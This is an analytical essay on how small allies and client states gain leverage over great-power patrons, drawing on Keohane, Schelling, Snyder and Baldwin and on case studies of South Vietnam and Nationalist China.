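# How Small Allies and Client States Gain Leverage over Great-Power Patrons

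## Patrons, clients and what gives a threat force

A patron is a great power that supplies a weaker state with protection, arms or money that the weaker state could not easily replace. The weaker state is its client, or its junior ally if a treaty binds the two. The patron often sets the terms, but clients have also obtained weapons their patrons meant to withhold, taken risks their patrons tried to prevent, and defied patrons they depended on for survival. Reverse leverage is a client's ability to make its patron do something it otherwise would not have done.

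The American political scientist Robert Keohane gave the puzzle its best-known form in "The Big Influence of Small Allies", a 1971 article in *Foreign Policy*. He attributed part of this influence to American commitments. As *Arms for influence?* (Spindel 2023) recounts, a small ally could exploit Washington's determination to stop countries falling to communism one after another. It did best as a loyal ally, which could criticise and ask for more without putting the alliance in doubt. Keohane also described how small allies worked outside formal talks between governments. They dealt separately with parts of the American government that had their own reasons to want the relationship, such as armed services that needed bases, and they courted American public opinion and private groups.

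Fifty years later James, in *Influencing the United States*, reworked Keohane's list from the allies' side, sorting the tactics into bargaining, lobbying (direct, indirect or through a diaspora) and political and institutional bonding. Only bargaining has to involve a threat. Some evidence suggests that the gentler methods work better, at least for some clients. *The Influence of Small States upon the Superpowers* (1975) rated five techniques that South Korea tried on the United States between 1950 and 1953. It found moral suasion the most effective, and refusal to cooperate and proposals made for bargaining advantage the least effective. But this is only one client in one war, and South Korea had an unusually good moral case because it was fighting for survival beside American troops.

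The puzzle persists after the Cold War. In *America's Ally Problem*, Shapiro (2024) points to the Biden administration, which announced in May 2024 that it would stop sending Israel certain weapons and a week later went ahead with a further $1 billion package. Shapiro attributes such behavior to the openness of American politics to foreign lobbying, American leaders' wish to be seen leading, and their belief that a broken promise anywhere weakens their promises everywhere. All three causes concern the patron, which suggests that a client's leverage may depend less on what the client has than on which patron it has.

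### What ties a patron to a client

Political scientists took the idea of patron and client from the study of domestic politics, where it describes relationships such as that between a politician and a business leader who supports him. Turner (2024), in *Interstate Patronage and Client State Repression*, lists five conditions for such a relationship: it joins two particular parties, they are unequal in power, each gives benefits on condition of getting some back, the exchange repeats over time, and either side can end the relationship. The last condition makes a threat to leave possible. Turner argues that it matters more between states than within them, because no higher authority holds a state in the relationship.

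Pashkov (2026), in *The Patron States and the Client States in International Politics*, adds that the obligations are usually vague. Debts build up and are settled later in votes, bases or diplomatic support, so a client has room to argue about what it owes. Pashkov dates the concept's arrival in international relations to the late 1980s, but Michael Handel had already used it in *Weak States in the International System* (1981), which treats the patron as an external source of strength for a state with limited resources of its own. The simplest way to secure that strength is a defence treaty or a clear public promise of help against attack. Christopher Shoemaker and John Spanier, in *Patron-Client State Relationships* (1984), make the rival patron central to their account. They argue that the client wants security, while the patron may want ideological agreement, diplomatic solidarity or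 a strategic advantage over the other superpower. A client that offers strategic advantage has the most leverage, because the rival may gain whatever the patron loses.

Each side also has something to fear from the other. *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics*, Glenn Snyder's 1984 article and still the usual starting point, describes two dangers in deciding whether to support an ally. One is abandonment, in which the ally leaves or fails to give the expected help. The other is entrapment, in which the ally pulls its partner into a conflict the partner did not want. Steps that reduce one danger tend to increase the other. A patron that promises firm support eases its client's fear of abandonment, but the client may then behave more boldly. The promise also reduces the patron's bargaining power, because a threat to withhold help is hard to reconcile with a public promise to give it.

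Later writers have narrowed Snyder's term "entrapment" to cases in which an ally's reckless conduct drags a state into a conflict against its own interests. A state is entangled when an alliance obliges it to act where it would rather stay out, even if its ally has done nothing rash. A patron that defends a blameless client against invasion is entangled, and it may well have accepted that risk when it signed the treaty. The distinction matters for leverage because the client's own conduct helps cause the war only in entrapment.

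### How weakness can help a bargainer

The economist Thomas Schelling, who had watched aid negotiations from the inside, offered the most influential explanation of why the weaker party can win. In a short 1993 memoir, *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, he recalled coming upon the idea in graduate school and then seeing it in practice continually during five years of work on the Marshall Plan and military aid.

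Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, argues that a bargainer gains by losing the freedom to give way. In his example, a house is worth $20,000 to its buyer. The seller knows this and has no reason to believe a claim that the buyer will pay no more than $16,000. But suppose the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party and will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. A price of $17,000 would then cost him $22,000 in total. That is more than the house is worth to him, so he would walk away, and the seller does best to accept $16,000. Schelling calls such a step a commitment. It makes a threat or promise believable by making it hard or impossible to back down.

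Weakness can also make a threat credible, even without a bet. Schelling imagines a man who knocks at a door and says he will stab himself on the porch unless he gets $10. He is more likely to get the money if his eyes are bloodshot. Schelling applies the same reasoning to governments. One that cannot collect taxes, or "muster the political unity to defend itself", may receive aid that a more capable government would be refused. Its weakness is persuasive because the donor can see that it has no better option.

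Schelling acknowledged that commitment has limits. It works only if the other side sees and understands it. It can also cause deadlock if the client locks itself into a position the patron cannot accept. The patron can often get around it, too. In the house example, the seller could pay the holder of the bet a small sum to release the buyer. Similarly, a client president who pleads that parliament will never agree gives the patron a reason to talk to parliament. Patrons can also bind themselves. Schelling's example is an American executive negotiating over foreign aid, whose position is firm because Congress will not reconvene to change the law that governs the aid.

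### Leaving, collapsing and acting recklessly

Clients' threats come in three main kinds, and patrons have different reasons to doubt each of them.

A client that threatens to leave says it will turn to another patron or make terms with the adversary. It would do so deliberately and expects to survive, so the patron mainly doubts whether anyone else will take it in. According to the Institute for Global Affairs' *Does the Security Assistance the US Provides Really Work?* (2026), American partners can now credibly threaten to hedge with other powers, which discourages Washington from attaching conditions to aid. During the Cold War, it argues, they had few other guarantors and had to fear abandonment themselves. That seems right for the East Asian allies on which its argument draws, but not everywhere. According to Spindel, King Hussein of Jordan raised the prospect of Soviet weapons with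 American officials in the mid-1960s. They thought Jordan "genuinely pro-West" but still armed it for fear of losing it. Clients' access to other patrons probably varied more by region than by era.

The threat of collapse differs from other threats because nobody has to decide to carry it out. The client's government tells the patron, or lets it see, that it will fall without more help. The patron's doubts are then about how close the government is to falling and whether the money would prevent it. A client can also make itself weaker than it needs to be. In *The strategy of conflict*, Schelling (1980) borrows Arthur Smithies's term "coercive deficiency" for the tactic of an agency that deliberately spends its yearly budget so early that its need for more becomes irresistible. A government that neglects its own taxes and army while a patron pays for both may be using the same tactic or may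 just be badly run, and the two are hard to tell apart from outside.

The third kind is a threat to act recklessly, by provoking or starting a war that the patron would have to join or watch its client lose. It need not sound like a threat. New Lines Magazine's *Historic Conflicts Teach Us About Current Small-State Leverage* describes how Miroslav Spalajković, Serbia's envoy in St Petersburg in 1914, assured the Russian foreign minister that Serbia would never act against Russia's will. But he cabled Belgrade that, with Russia so determined, an Austro-Hungarian attack was "desirable". Historians still debate whether Russian support was as solid as he reported, but the cable shows that he wanted a wider war because he expected Russia to fight it.

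### When the patron gives in

A simple inequality helps to keep these cases apart. It is a deliberate simplification and comes from none of the authors above. The patron concedes when

D + F < p × C

where D is the cost of the concession, F the cost of the further demands it invites, p the probability that the threatened event happens if the patron refuses, and C the damage that event would do to the patron.

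Suppose D = 10, F = 5 and C = 100, in any unit. The patron loses 15 by conceding. If it thinks the probability of the threatened event is p = 0.2, its expected loss from refusing is 20, so it concedes. At p = 0.1 the expected loss from refusing is only 10, so it refuses. It concedes when p is above 0.15 and refuses when p is below that. Only the patron's belief differs between the two cases, which is why clients work so hard to influence that belief and why patrons work so hard to find out whether they are being bluffed.

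F is easy to overlook. Without it the line would fall at 0.1, so the prospect of repeat demands raises the line by half and makes this patron harder to move. Schelling notes that bargainers readily use the defence "If I did it for you I'd have to do it for everyone else". A patron with many clients can say this with some conviction. But having many clients can also raise C, if the other clients would take the loss of one as a sign that they are next, and it is not obvious in advance which effect is larger.

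The inequality also applies only if a concession removes the danger completely. If the concession only cuts the chance of collapse from 0.2 to 0.1, the patron gives up 15 to reduce its expected loss by 10, and should refuse. This matters most with failing clients, because a government too weak to survive alone may also be too weak to use the help.

The inequality best shows why a ruinous threat is hard to believe. The acts that would hurt a patron most tend to destroy the client first. Suppose the client would lose 200 by starting a war but only 20, in aid and pride, by backing down. A client free to choose will back down, and the patron can work this out too, so p falls towards zero. Making the threat more terrible does not help much. If C rises to 1,000 but the patron puts p at 0.01, its expected loss from refusing is 10, and it still refuses.

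A threat can still be credible, usually because the client does not fully control whether it is carried out. A government does not choose to collapse, so a patron can believe its warning of collapse even though collapse would ruin it. A client can take smaller steps, such as raids or troop movements, each of which it can survive but which add to the risk of an unintended war. A leader's interests may also differ from the country's. A president who expects to lose office, or his life, if he yields may prefer a gamble that is terrible for the nation, and a patron that estimates p from the national interest will then set it too low. Protection itself may encourage such gambles. This is the problem of moral hazard, in which a party takes greater risks because it expects someone else to bear part of the losses.

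### Extorted or freely given

It is easy to see leverage where there was none, and the phrase "tyranny of the weak" has encouraged this mistake. New Lines Magazine credits the phrase to Henry Kissinger without giving a source. Its origin is unclear, but Astri Suhrke's *Gratuity or Tyranny* (1973) describes a debate over it that Vietnam and the Middle East had "revived", so both the phrase and the debate predate 1973. The title refers to the question of whether a client that does well out of its patron has extorted the gain or the patron has given it willingly.

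In *Power Analysis and World Politics*, a 1979 review article, Baldwin defines power in the standard way, as A getting B to do something B would not otherwise do. By this definition, a concession shows that a client had leverage only if the patron would not have made it unasked, however much the client demanded or received. Baldwin also insists on specifying who is influencing whom, and over what. A client may have a great deal of influence over the size of its aid budget and none over whether the patron makes peace.

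Some famous concessions look like weaker evidence of client leverage under this test. Shapiro cites the security guarantees that the United States gave the Baltic states in 2004 as an example of American indulgence, but by his own account Washington gave them largely because it did not expect Russia ever to threaten those countries. That is closer to a low-risk gift than to extortion. Suhrke observes that Chiang Kai-shek's threats to "liberate" mainland China suited the Eisenhower administration in 1953 because they put pressure on Beijing to accept an armistice in Korea, even though they look like a client's attempt to drag its patron into war. Suhrke also notes that American generals had suggested a security pact with South Korea in April 1953, two months before Syngman Rhee tried to wreck that armistice.

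The test requires evidence about events that never happened. The best substitute is usually the patron's internal record of what officials planned before the demand arrived, what they said against it, and what changed their minds. Even that record can mislead, because a patron that foresees a client's threat may concede before anyone makes it. The decision will then look free in the record, although fear of the client drove it. "Unasked" therefore has to mean without pressure from the client, including pressure the patron only expected.

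## Unequal stakes and attention

A client can sometimes get its way without making threats because the issue matters more to it than to its patron. An arms delivery may decide whether a small country's government survives, but it is one of hundreds of matters before the patron's officials. Wilcox (1967), in *The Influence of Small States in a Changing World*, argued that small states had gained more from American aid than the United States had. Wilcox attributed this partly to Cold War competition, but more to small states bargaining for specific interests while great powers bargained for general ones.

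This argument often fails to separate interest, attention and willingness to accept harm. Interest is how much a side stands to gain or lose, attention is how much time and thought its leaders give to the question, and willingness to accept harm is how much it will endure before giving way. A president may have a great deal at stake in a country he has not thought about for a year, and a government may give in even with everything at stake because it sees no hope in resisting.

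### Stakes and the willingness to pay

The best-known account of unequal stakes is about great powers' enemies rather than their clients. Mack (1975), in *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars*, asked how insurgents in Indochina, Algeria and elsewhere outlasted industrial powers they could not defeat militarily. The insurgents could not invade France or the United States, so the war was "limited" for the outside power, whose survival was never threatened, but "total" for the insurgents, who faced occupation.

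Unlike a total war, a limited war has to compete for money and men with everything else that politicians and voters want, so losses that are small relative to the country's resources can still be politically unbearable. At their peak in 1968, American troops in Vietnam amounted to only about a quarter of one percent of the American population. The French army won the Battle of Algiers outright, but France gave up the war within a few years. Mack thought this happened to dictatorships too. Portugal's dictatorship allowed no popular protest against its wars in Africa, but its ruling elite still disagreed about whether the colonies were worth keeping if that meant staying distant from the European Community.

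High stakes do not guarantee a willingness to suffer. Mack observes that in most of occupied Europe during the Second World War, the majority thought surrender was better than resistance until the war turned against Germany. They had as much at stake as the Vietnamese or the Algerians later did, but for several years they had less reason to think that resistance would work. Inflicting more pain also does not always make a weak opponent give in. In *Contra Schelling* (2025), the American political scientist Brantly Womack points out that Schelling did not foresee in 1966 that North Vietnam would keep fighting after American bombing had shown what Washington was prepared to do.

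Only part of this applies to clients. An insurgent needs nothing from the power it is fighting, but a client needs its patron, so it has a high stake in the relationship as well as in the question under dispute. This makes it stubborn about the question but careful with its patron. North Vietnam was careful with China. Womack writes in *China and Vietnam* (2006) that the two countries' differences grew from the mid-1960s but went unspoken because Hanoi depended on Chinese aid.

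The patron also has separate stakes in the client as a whole and in the particular concession. If the patron cares little about the client, then C, the damage it would suffer from the threatened event, is small, and it can let the client go. The client does best when the patron badly wants to keep it but cares little about what it is asking for, so that C is large and D, the patron's loss from making the concession, is small. Knowing only that the weaker side "cares more" is not enough to tell whether a client is in that position.

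### Who is watching

Womack treats an unequal relationship as two relationships, because each side sees it differently. Relative to its size, the weaker state is more exposed to the stronger one, so it watches more closely. The stronger state has other concerns and makes mistakes of inattention, while the weaker state makes mistakes of overattention, reading meaning into acts that had none. In a crisis, each kind of mistake can make the other worse.

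Womack (2015) gives an example from a visit to Hanoi during the years of Chinese-Vietnamese hostility. Young researchers at a foreign policy institute reported that Chinese border authorities were forcing the pregnant Vietnamese wives of Chinese farmers back across the border. The researchers believed China was trying to infiltrate Vietnam with the children of Chinese fathers. Womack thought it more likely that Chinese villages had to meet strict birth quotas and that foreign wives were the easiest people to expel. The researchers knew far more about the border than Womack did, but they assumed separate local offices were carrying out a single plan.

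Close attention therefore gives a client detailed knowledge of its patron, but not always a correct reading of the patron's intentions. The knowledge is still useful. A client's president may handle the relationship personally for a decade, while the patron leaves it to officials who change posts every few years and whose work is easier when relations are friendly. The client remembers what earlier officials promised and knows which agency is sympathetic. Keohane noticed small allies using sympathetic agencies in Washington. But Womack's evidence is mostly about misunderstanding and does not show how often closer attention wins a concession.

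A patron's inattention probably helps a client keep what it has more than it helps it get something new. A client can ignore a condition on its aid if no senior official checks whether it has complied. But a treaty or a large new weapons programme requires a decision from the patron's leaders, who may never make one if they aren't paying attention. *A Small State's Guide to Influence in World Politics* (Long 2022) advises a small state to ask how far its wishes differ from the great power's existing policy, how prominent the issue is for policymakers there, and whether those policymakers agree. It also discusses making an issue more prominent as a strategy, which would be pointless if inattention always helped the weaker side.

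Long also pairs successes with failures. In dealings over military bases, El Salvador gained benefits and more room to act, while Honduras gave up more for declining benefits. Both small Central American states have far more at stake in the relationship than the United States does, so unequal stakes cannot explain why their results differed.

### Baldwin's reply

Baldwin doubts that the puzzle, which he calls "the paradox of unrealized power", is much of a paradox. The usual explanation is that the strong state had the means to win but lacked the skill or the will to use them, like a card player who plays a good hand badly. Baldwin prefers to say that the state's means were suited to a different contest, as if it held a great bridge hand but "happened to be playing poker".

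Baldwin argues that political resources, unlike money, are hard to convert from one use to another. The owner of an oilfield can sell it and buy a factory. Nuclear weapons may deter a nuclear attack, but they were little use for rescuing the *Pueblo*, the American intelligence ship that North Korea seized in 1968. A resource can even become a handicap, as in Baldwin's example of a candidate who tries to win a mayoral election in New Haven by threatening the voters with nuclear attack. So a state may be strong in one dispute and weak in the next, which is surprising only if one judges its power by adding up its tanks and income.

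Habeeb's *Power and Tactics in International Negotiation* (1988) offers a way to judge strength in a single dispute. Military capability works through each side's commitment, its ability to bring about the result alone, and its alternatives to continuing the talks. Commitment here means how much a side wants a settlement, not Schelling's tactic of giving up the freedom to retreat. A client may have good alternatives even when it is poor and badly armed. Womack notes that present-day Vietnam has partnerships with China, Russia, the United States, India, Japan and Australia, and that each partnership strengthens its bargaining position with the others.

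*The Panama Canal Negotiations*, by Habeeb and Zartman, follows the dispute from the riots in the American-run Canal Zone in January 1964 to the signing of a new treaty in 1977, under which Panama took over the canal at the end of 1999. The United States had an overwhelming military advantage throughout and could have held the canal by force, but it could not make Panamanians accept an American zone across the middle of their country. Panama also had few alternatives, which may help explain why reaching a treaty took thirteen years.

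Long (2017) makes a similar argument in *It's Not the Size, It's the Relationship* and concludes that scholars should stop trying to define a "small state" at all. Mexico had 113 million people and the world's eleventh-largest economy, so nobody would call it small, yet its relationship with the United States is plainly unequal. A relationship may also be very unequal militarily but less so economically or diplomatically. Long adds that differences in attention and political will can partly offset a material gap.

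Baldwin's reply explains cases in which the patron's famous strengths had little to do with the dispute, and Panama is largely one of these. But many disputes between patrons and clients are different. A patron that supplies most of a client's ammunition and wants a say in how the client fights has exactly the right resource for the dispute. If the client defies it and the ammunition keeps coming, a lack of relevant resources can't explain the patron's failure. Much of the puzzle then remains, because one still has to ask how cutting off the supply would harm the patron, or why its government cannot agree to do so.

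The reply can also become circular, because after any surprising result an observer can define the dispute narrowly enough to make the winner look like the stronger party all along. Baldwin wanted analysts to specify the dispute beforehand so that their predictions would improve. Two of Habeeb's factors, alternatives and unilateral control, are useful for this because an outsider can often check them in advance. How much each side wants a settlement is harder to know, because both have reasons to disguise it.

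### Why the largest ally pays most

Unequal stakes also affect who pays for a common defence. *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (Olson and Zeckhauser, 1966) mathematically models an alliance's defence as a public good, which benefits every member and from which none can easily be excluded. In this model, each member buys more defence only while the added benefit to itself exceeds the cost.

Suppose each ally values total defence X at v times the natural logarithm of X, and each unit costs 1. One more unit is worth v/X, so an ally wants more until X = v, when that value equals the cost. If v is 100 for a large ally and 10 for a small one, they would buy 100 and 10 units respectively on their own. In an alliance, once the large ally has bought 100, a further unit costs 1 but is worth only 10/100, or 0.1, to the small ally, so the small ally buys nothing. If it did buy 10, the large ally would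 cut back to 90 and the total would stay at 100. The alliance also underspends, because the allies' combined valuations would justify 110 units.

The same example shows why the large ally has trouble making the small one pay. Suppose it demands that the small ally pay for 10 of the 100 units, and threatens otherwise to halve total defence to 50. The small ally would lose about 7 from the cut but save 10 by refusing, so it would refuse even if it believed the threat. The large ally would lose about 19, after counting the money it saved. To collect the 10, it would have to threaten to cut defence below about 37 units, and carrying out that threat would leave it about 37 worse off.

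This is free-riding, and the prediction is known in the literature as the "exploitation hypothesis" (Shimizu 2015, *Economics of Alliances*). But it is not reverse leverage in the sense used here, because the large ally would have bought the 100 units anyway. The small ally gains the ability to resist a demand, and only where defence is truly shared. A patron can stop sending shells to one client without weakening its own army, so the model fits NATO much better than a bilateral aid programme.

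The early figures broadly supported the theory. In 1964 the United States spent 9.0 percent of its national product on defence, West Germany 5.5 percent, Denmark 3.3 percent and Luxembourg 1.7 percent. Portugal was an exception, spending 7.7 percent despite having one of NATO's smallest economies. Zeckhauser (2015), in *Mancur Olson and the Tragedy of the Unbalanced Commons*, explains that Portugal was paying to hold its colonies, a benefit its allies did not share. He also recalls that his superiors at RAND, the research organisation where the work began, had wanted an argument for making the allies pay more. They were very disappointed to learn that the allies were already paying about what one should expect.

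Later studies have given the theory less support. The economist Todd Sandler and several co-authors argued that defence spending buys private benefits, such as control of a country's own territory, as well as shared deterrence. They found that the link between an ally's size and its burden weakened after NATO began relying more on conventional forces in the late 1960s. In 2021 the political scientist Joshua Alley studied many alliances besides NATO and found little support for the predicted link. The usual measure of burden, defence spending relative to national income, is also open to dispute because, according to E-International Relations, comparisons change depending on whether incomes are adjusted for price differences.

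An ally's exposure to danger now seems to affect its defence spending at least as much as its size does. NATO estimates that in 2024 Poland spent about 4.1 percent of its national income on defence, more than the United States at about 3.4 percent, and tiny Estonia roughly matched the American share. Olson and Zeckhauser had allowed that in all-out war or exceptional insecurity, a country might not cut its own effort when its allies do more. Britain, for example, kept up its war effort between 1941 and 1944 as American forces grew.

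### When a crisis gets the leader's attention

A crisis can also end the client's advantage in attention within a day, because the client watches more closely only while the patron's leaders are busy elsewhere. Womack observes that Vietnam becomes very important to China only when Chinese leaders connect it with some global force, such as imperialism or Soviet power. In the late 1970s Vietnam, which had recently defeated the United States and allied with Moscow, dropped its wartime deference to China. China invaded in 1979, and the two countries remained hostile until 1991. Vietnam suffered severely, although China did not gain control of it.

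The case is an imperfect test, because Vietnam was no longer China's client by the time of the invasion and China's stakes had risen along with its attention. But it does show a difficulty with playing one patron against another. The prospect of a rival moving in makes a client more valuable to its patron, but is also what is most likely to draw the leader's attention to the client's conduct.

A crisis does not necessarily leave the client weaker overall. If the patron's leaders decide that losing the client would be a disaster, C rises, and they may concede more than their officials would have. But the leaders also have the authority to cut the client off. They are more likely than the officials who normally handle the relationship to consider F, the further demands that a concession would invite, because they also deal with the other clients.

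## Leverage from the threat of collapse: South Vietnam and Nationalist China

When a patron's leaders declare a client vital, they weaken their best threat against it, which is cutting off aid. A cutoff would make a fragile client more likely to fall, which the patron is paying to prevent. The client's rulers can see this, so they expect the aid to continue whatever they do. They can then refuse any reform that would endanger their hold on power, even one the patron thinks the country needs to survive.

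The inequality D + F < p × C covers this case if continued aid counts as the concession and p is the amount by which a cut-off would raise the chance of collapse. Suppose the aid costs the patron 10 and the patron values the client's survival at 100. If a cut-off would raise the chance of collapse from 0.2 to 0.5, the patron would save 10 but lose an expected 30, so it will not carry out a threat to cut off aid. The threat becomes believable if the patron comes to value the client's survival at only 20, because the expected loss falls to 6. It also becomes believable if the client is so close to collapse that aid hardly matters. If a cut-off would raise the chance of collapse only from 0.90 to 0.95, the expected loss is 5, even with survival valued at 100. So a client gains the most leverage from its weakness when it badly needs the aid and can still use it to avoid collapse.

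The client's ruler also weighs the risk of reforming against the risk of losing aid. Suppose a reform would raise his chance of losing power by 20 percentage points, and a loss of aid would raise it by 50. He does best to refuse the reform unless he thinks the chance that the patron will cut off aid in response is above 40 percent.

A client government may not have to warn its patron that it could collapse, since a collapse can happen without anyone choosing it. Robert Komer ran the American pacification programme in South Vietnam (the effort to secure the countryside and win over its people) in 1967 and 1968. In *Bureaucracy Does Its Thing*, a later study of why the United States had achieved so little there, Komer (1972) describes American officials in 1964 who held back from pressing the Saigon government because they feared that pressure would hasten its collapse. They had reached that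 view by watching the government, and South Vietnam's leaders did not need to encourage it.

### What Washington asked of Saigon

The American commitment grew out of the domino theory, President Eisenhower's argument that if Indochina fell, communism would spread rapidly through Southeast Asia. *Cold War Agency* (DeSormier, 2017) recounts how Washington tied its security interests in the region to the success of one man, Ngo Dinh Diem, who came to power in Saigon in 1954.

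Early in 1961 the new Kennedy administration made extra aid depend on reforms and held it back for some months, but Diem changed very little. In May Washington gave up and tried to win his confidence instead. In Komer's view, this persuaded Diem that the Americans had no alternative to him. The insurgency grew, and that autumn Kennedy tried again, offering more help if Diem would put his government on a wartime footing, give its agencies real authority, overhaul the military command and let Americans share in decisions. Diem rejected this "limited partnership", and Washington soon backed away from its hard demands.

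John Kenneth Galbraith, the economist and US ambassador to India, stopped in Vietnam at Kennedy's request and cabled that Diem would not reform "because he cannot". Galbraith thought Diem sensed that his rivals would throw him out if he let power go.

South Vietnamese generals overthrew Ngo Dinh Diem in November 1963, in a coup that American pressure had helped to trigger. The governments that followed were weaker but no more willing to do what Washington asked. In December 1964 Ambassador Maxwell Taylor gave the civilian premier, Tran Van Huong, a list of nine things his government had to do before the United States would act against North Vietnam. The generals promptly moved against Huong's cabinet, and when Taylor rebuked them, they came close to expelling him. They removed Huong in January 1965, and Washington let it happen because it feared a collapse or a neutralist government. Within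 weeks American aircraft were bombing the North, although Saigon had not met the spirit of Taylor's conditions. That failure had become the main reason for the United States to step in.

Saigon kept refusing American advice on how to fight the insurgency. *The client gets a vote* (Hazelton, 2018) examined the internal papers of the American military advisory mission from 1954 to 1965. It found that advisers from headquarters down to the provinces urged most of what Andrew Krepinevich's *The Army and Vietnam* (1986) says they neglected, including small patrols, local defence forces, honest administration and decent treatment of villagers. Many accounts follow Krepinevich in blaming American officers for not understanding how to fight an insurgency.

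Hazelton argues that the South Vietnamese elite resisted reform because they saw it as regime suicide. Officials bought their posts and expected a return on the investment. Diem deployed the army to make a coup difficult, and promotion on merit would have deprived him of one way to reward loyalty. The elite welcomed American help in building a larger army because that strengthened the existing order, but resisted help in making it more professional. Some advisers' plans included instructions on helping civilians, but these were missing from the Vietnamese versions.

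In October 1964 General William Westmoreland, the American commander, told Taylor that Vietnamese officials believed the United States was "irrevocably committed" to them and would send massive aid without getting anything in return. Hazelton adds that the South Vietnamese elite may not have fully shared the aim of victory, because it was profiting from the aid that came with the war. She claims only that the Americans wanted the reforms and could not get them, not that the reforms would have defeated the insurgency.

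### The aid Komer would not suspend

Komer agreed that Saigon had the upper hand ("We became their prisoners rather than they ours") but put more of the blame on Washington. American agencies disliked pressing any foreign government, and they treated South Vietnam as both sovereign and able to do what it had promised. Komer thought they had little to lose by pushing harder, since the United States ended up sending half a million troops instead.

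His best evidence comes from the provinces. In September 1965 the American aid agency withdrew its staff and support from Binh Tuy province, where it believed the province chief was misusing funds. Saigon soon removed him, but the press noticed, and Ambassador Henry Cabot Lodge told the agency not to do it again. In 1967 Komer's organisation successfully used the same tactic in Bien Hoa province, cutting off aid for eleven weeks. It also forced corrections by withdrawing support from police companies that local officials were misusing. The American military command never withheld support from a South Vietnamese unit, whatever the unit had done.

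Yet Komer himself did not use aid this way in his campaign against corrupt and incompetent officials. His staff collected evidence on them and passed it to their Vietnamese superiors. According to The Foreign Service Journal (2016), the original plan was to suspend assistance if Saigon ignored the evidence, but Komer would not go that far because it was very hard to propose weakening an ally in the middle of a war. Saigon dismissed a limited number of officers, with no guarantee that their successors would be better.

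The difference in stakes helps explain this apparent inconsistency. Eleven weeks without aid in one province could not bring down the state, so the threat was believable and carried little risk. A general suspension might have brought it down, and everyone in Saigon knew that. The local successes also required much smaller concessions from the regime. Replacing a province chief meant removing one of the president's own clients, whereas sharing power might have ended his presidency.

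As the American stake grew, it became harder for Washington to threaten anything bigger. Taylor warned in February 1965 that once American troops took on ground combat, Saigon would try to shift more of it onto them, and it largely did. Komer noticed the reverse after 1968, when the Americans began to limit their commitment. South Vietnam at last mobilised its manpower fully, and in 1970 it passed a radical land reform that the Americans had urged for years without success. Land reform was one of the measures the elite had most resisted, so its passage counts against the strongest version of Hazelton's argument, though Hazelton's evidence stops in 1965. The American withdrawal may not have been the only cause, because the communists' Tet Offensive, a wave of attacks on South Vietnam's cities in early 1968, had badly frightened the government at about the same time.

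### How often local partners comply

The political scientist Barbara Elias has counted what happened to such demands in Vietnam, a notorious case, and in other wars. Her book *Why Allies Rebel* (2020) uses thousands of government documents to identify 460 specific requests by intervening powers to their local partners in five wars. These were the American wars in Vietnam, Iraq and Afghanistan, the Soviet war in Afghanistan, and India's intervention in Sri Lanka. The book adds four more wars, using secondary accounts and outside observers.

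Clients complied fully with about a third of the requests, partly with a third and not at all with a third, in much the same proportions from war to war. In the chapter *The USA in Vietnam*, Elias identifies 105 American requests between 1964 and 1973 and finds that compliance rose sharply after Tet. That suggests a frightened client cooperates more, which counts against the idea that clients simply grow bolder as their position worsens.

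The even split into thirds is easy to overinterpret. A request to improve a development programme counts the same as one that would make a ruler lose his allies in the army. By Baldwin's test, compliance does not show influence if the client already wanted to do what was asked. The count may also omit requests that officials never made because they expected a refusal.

In *The Critical Ally*, the 2013 dissertation behind the book, Elias argues that compliance depends on whether the two sides want the same thing and whether the patron could do it alone. When the patron can act alone, a client that agrees tends to leave the work to the patron, while a client that disagrees has a reason to take part, since the patron will otherwise act without it. A review by PRIO, the Peace Research Institute Oslo, calls the second case the only one in which the patron has significant leverage. Most of the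 reforms that Washington wanted from Diem did not fit that case, because American officials could not promote Vietnamese officers or share out Vietnamese ministries by themselves.

Compliance also had little effect on who won. Elias points out that patrons did not always give good advice, and that a relatively strong partner such as Sri Lanka could reject its patron's advice and still fight insurgents effectively.

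### Thieu and the peace terms

Nguyen Van Thieu, South Vietnam's president from 1967, faced less pressure to reform than Diem had. President Nixon told a British adviser that he "didn't care what Thieu did as long as it helped the war". Lovell (2013), in *See It Through with Nguyen Van Thieu*, argues that the administration thought nobody else in Saigon could do the job, and traces this belief to racist assumptions about the Vietnamese. The apparent lack of a successor protected Thieu, because the United States had to treat his fall as the fall of the state.

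When Washington did want changes, Thieu often conceded little. American officials had hoped that the 1971 presidential election would make his government more legitimate, but he ended up as the only candidate. They also wanted abler generals. According to Cooley's *Understanding the Failure of the US Security Transfer during the Vietnam War*, Thieu preferred political loyalists because he feared a coup, and Washington kept the aid unconditional largely because it feared weakening him. Hoang Xuan Lam, who had led a badly planned operation in Laos in 1971, was still commanding the northernmost military region when North Vietnam launched a major offensive in the spring of 1972. Thieu replaced him only in May, after the city of Quang Tri fell.

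That October Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, agreed a draft peace settlement with Hanoi. Thieu objected to many of its provisions, above all to one that let North Vietnamese troops stay in the South after the ceasefire. Kissinger took dozens of Thieu's proposed changes back to Hanoi's negotiators, who hardened their position. The talks broke down, and Nixon bombed the North heavily in late December. The agreement of January 1973 still left the troops in place. Thieu gave in to it after Nixon told him that the United States would sign without him if necessary, and that American aid would then end.

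Cooley calls this the only time in the war that Washington made aid conditional, and takes its success as a sign that conditions would have worked on the generals too. Komer's account of 1961 and 1964 contradicts the first claim. The second does not follow, because Nixon could make peace with Hanoi without Saigon, which is when Elias expects a client to give way. The threat to end aid was also easier to believe than before, because many in Congress wanted to end it anyway.

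Thieu did get something for holding out. He delayed the agreement by about three months, during which the United States rushed him large numbers of aircraft, armoured vehicles and artillery pieces. Nixon also promised him, in private letters, that the United States would retaliate forcefully if Hanoi broke the agreement. The weapons are doubtful evidence of leverage, because the agreement was going to restrict new deliveries, which gave Washington its own reason to hurry. The letters look more like a real gain, since Nixon wrote them to win Thieu's consent, but a secret promise was easy for him to make at the time and did not bind Congress.

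### When the patron lets the client fall

China's Nationalist government under Chiang Kai-shek had found the limit of this kind of leverage a generation earlier. In December 1945 President Truman sent General George Marshall to arrange a ceasefire and a coalition between the Nationalists and the Communists. Truman said publicly that a China torn by civil strife was not a proper place for American assistance. In private, Marshall asked what he should do if Chiang refused reasonable concessions, and Truman agreed that the United States would have to keep backing Chiang. Before Marshall left for China, then, the administration had already decided not to carry out in full its threat to withhold aid.

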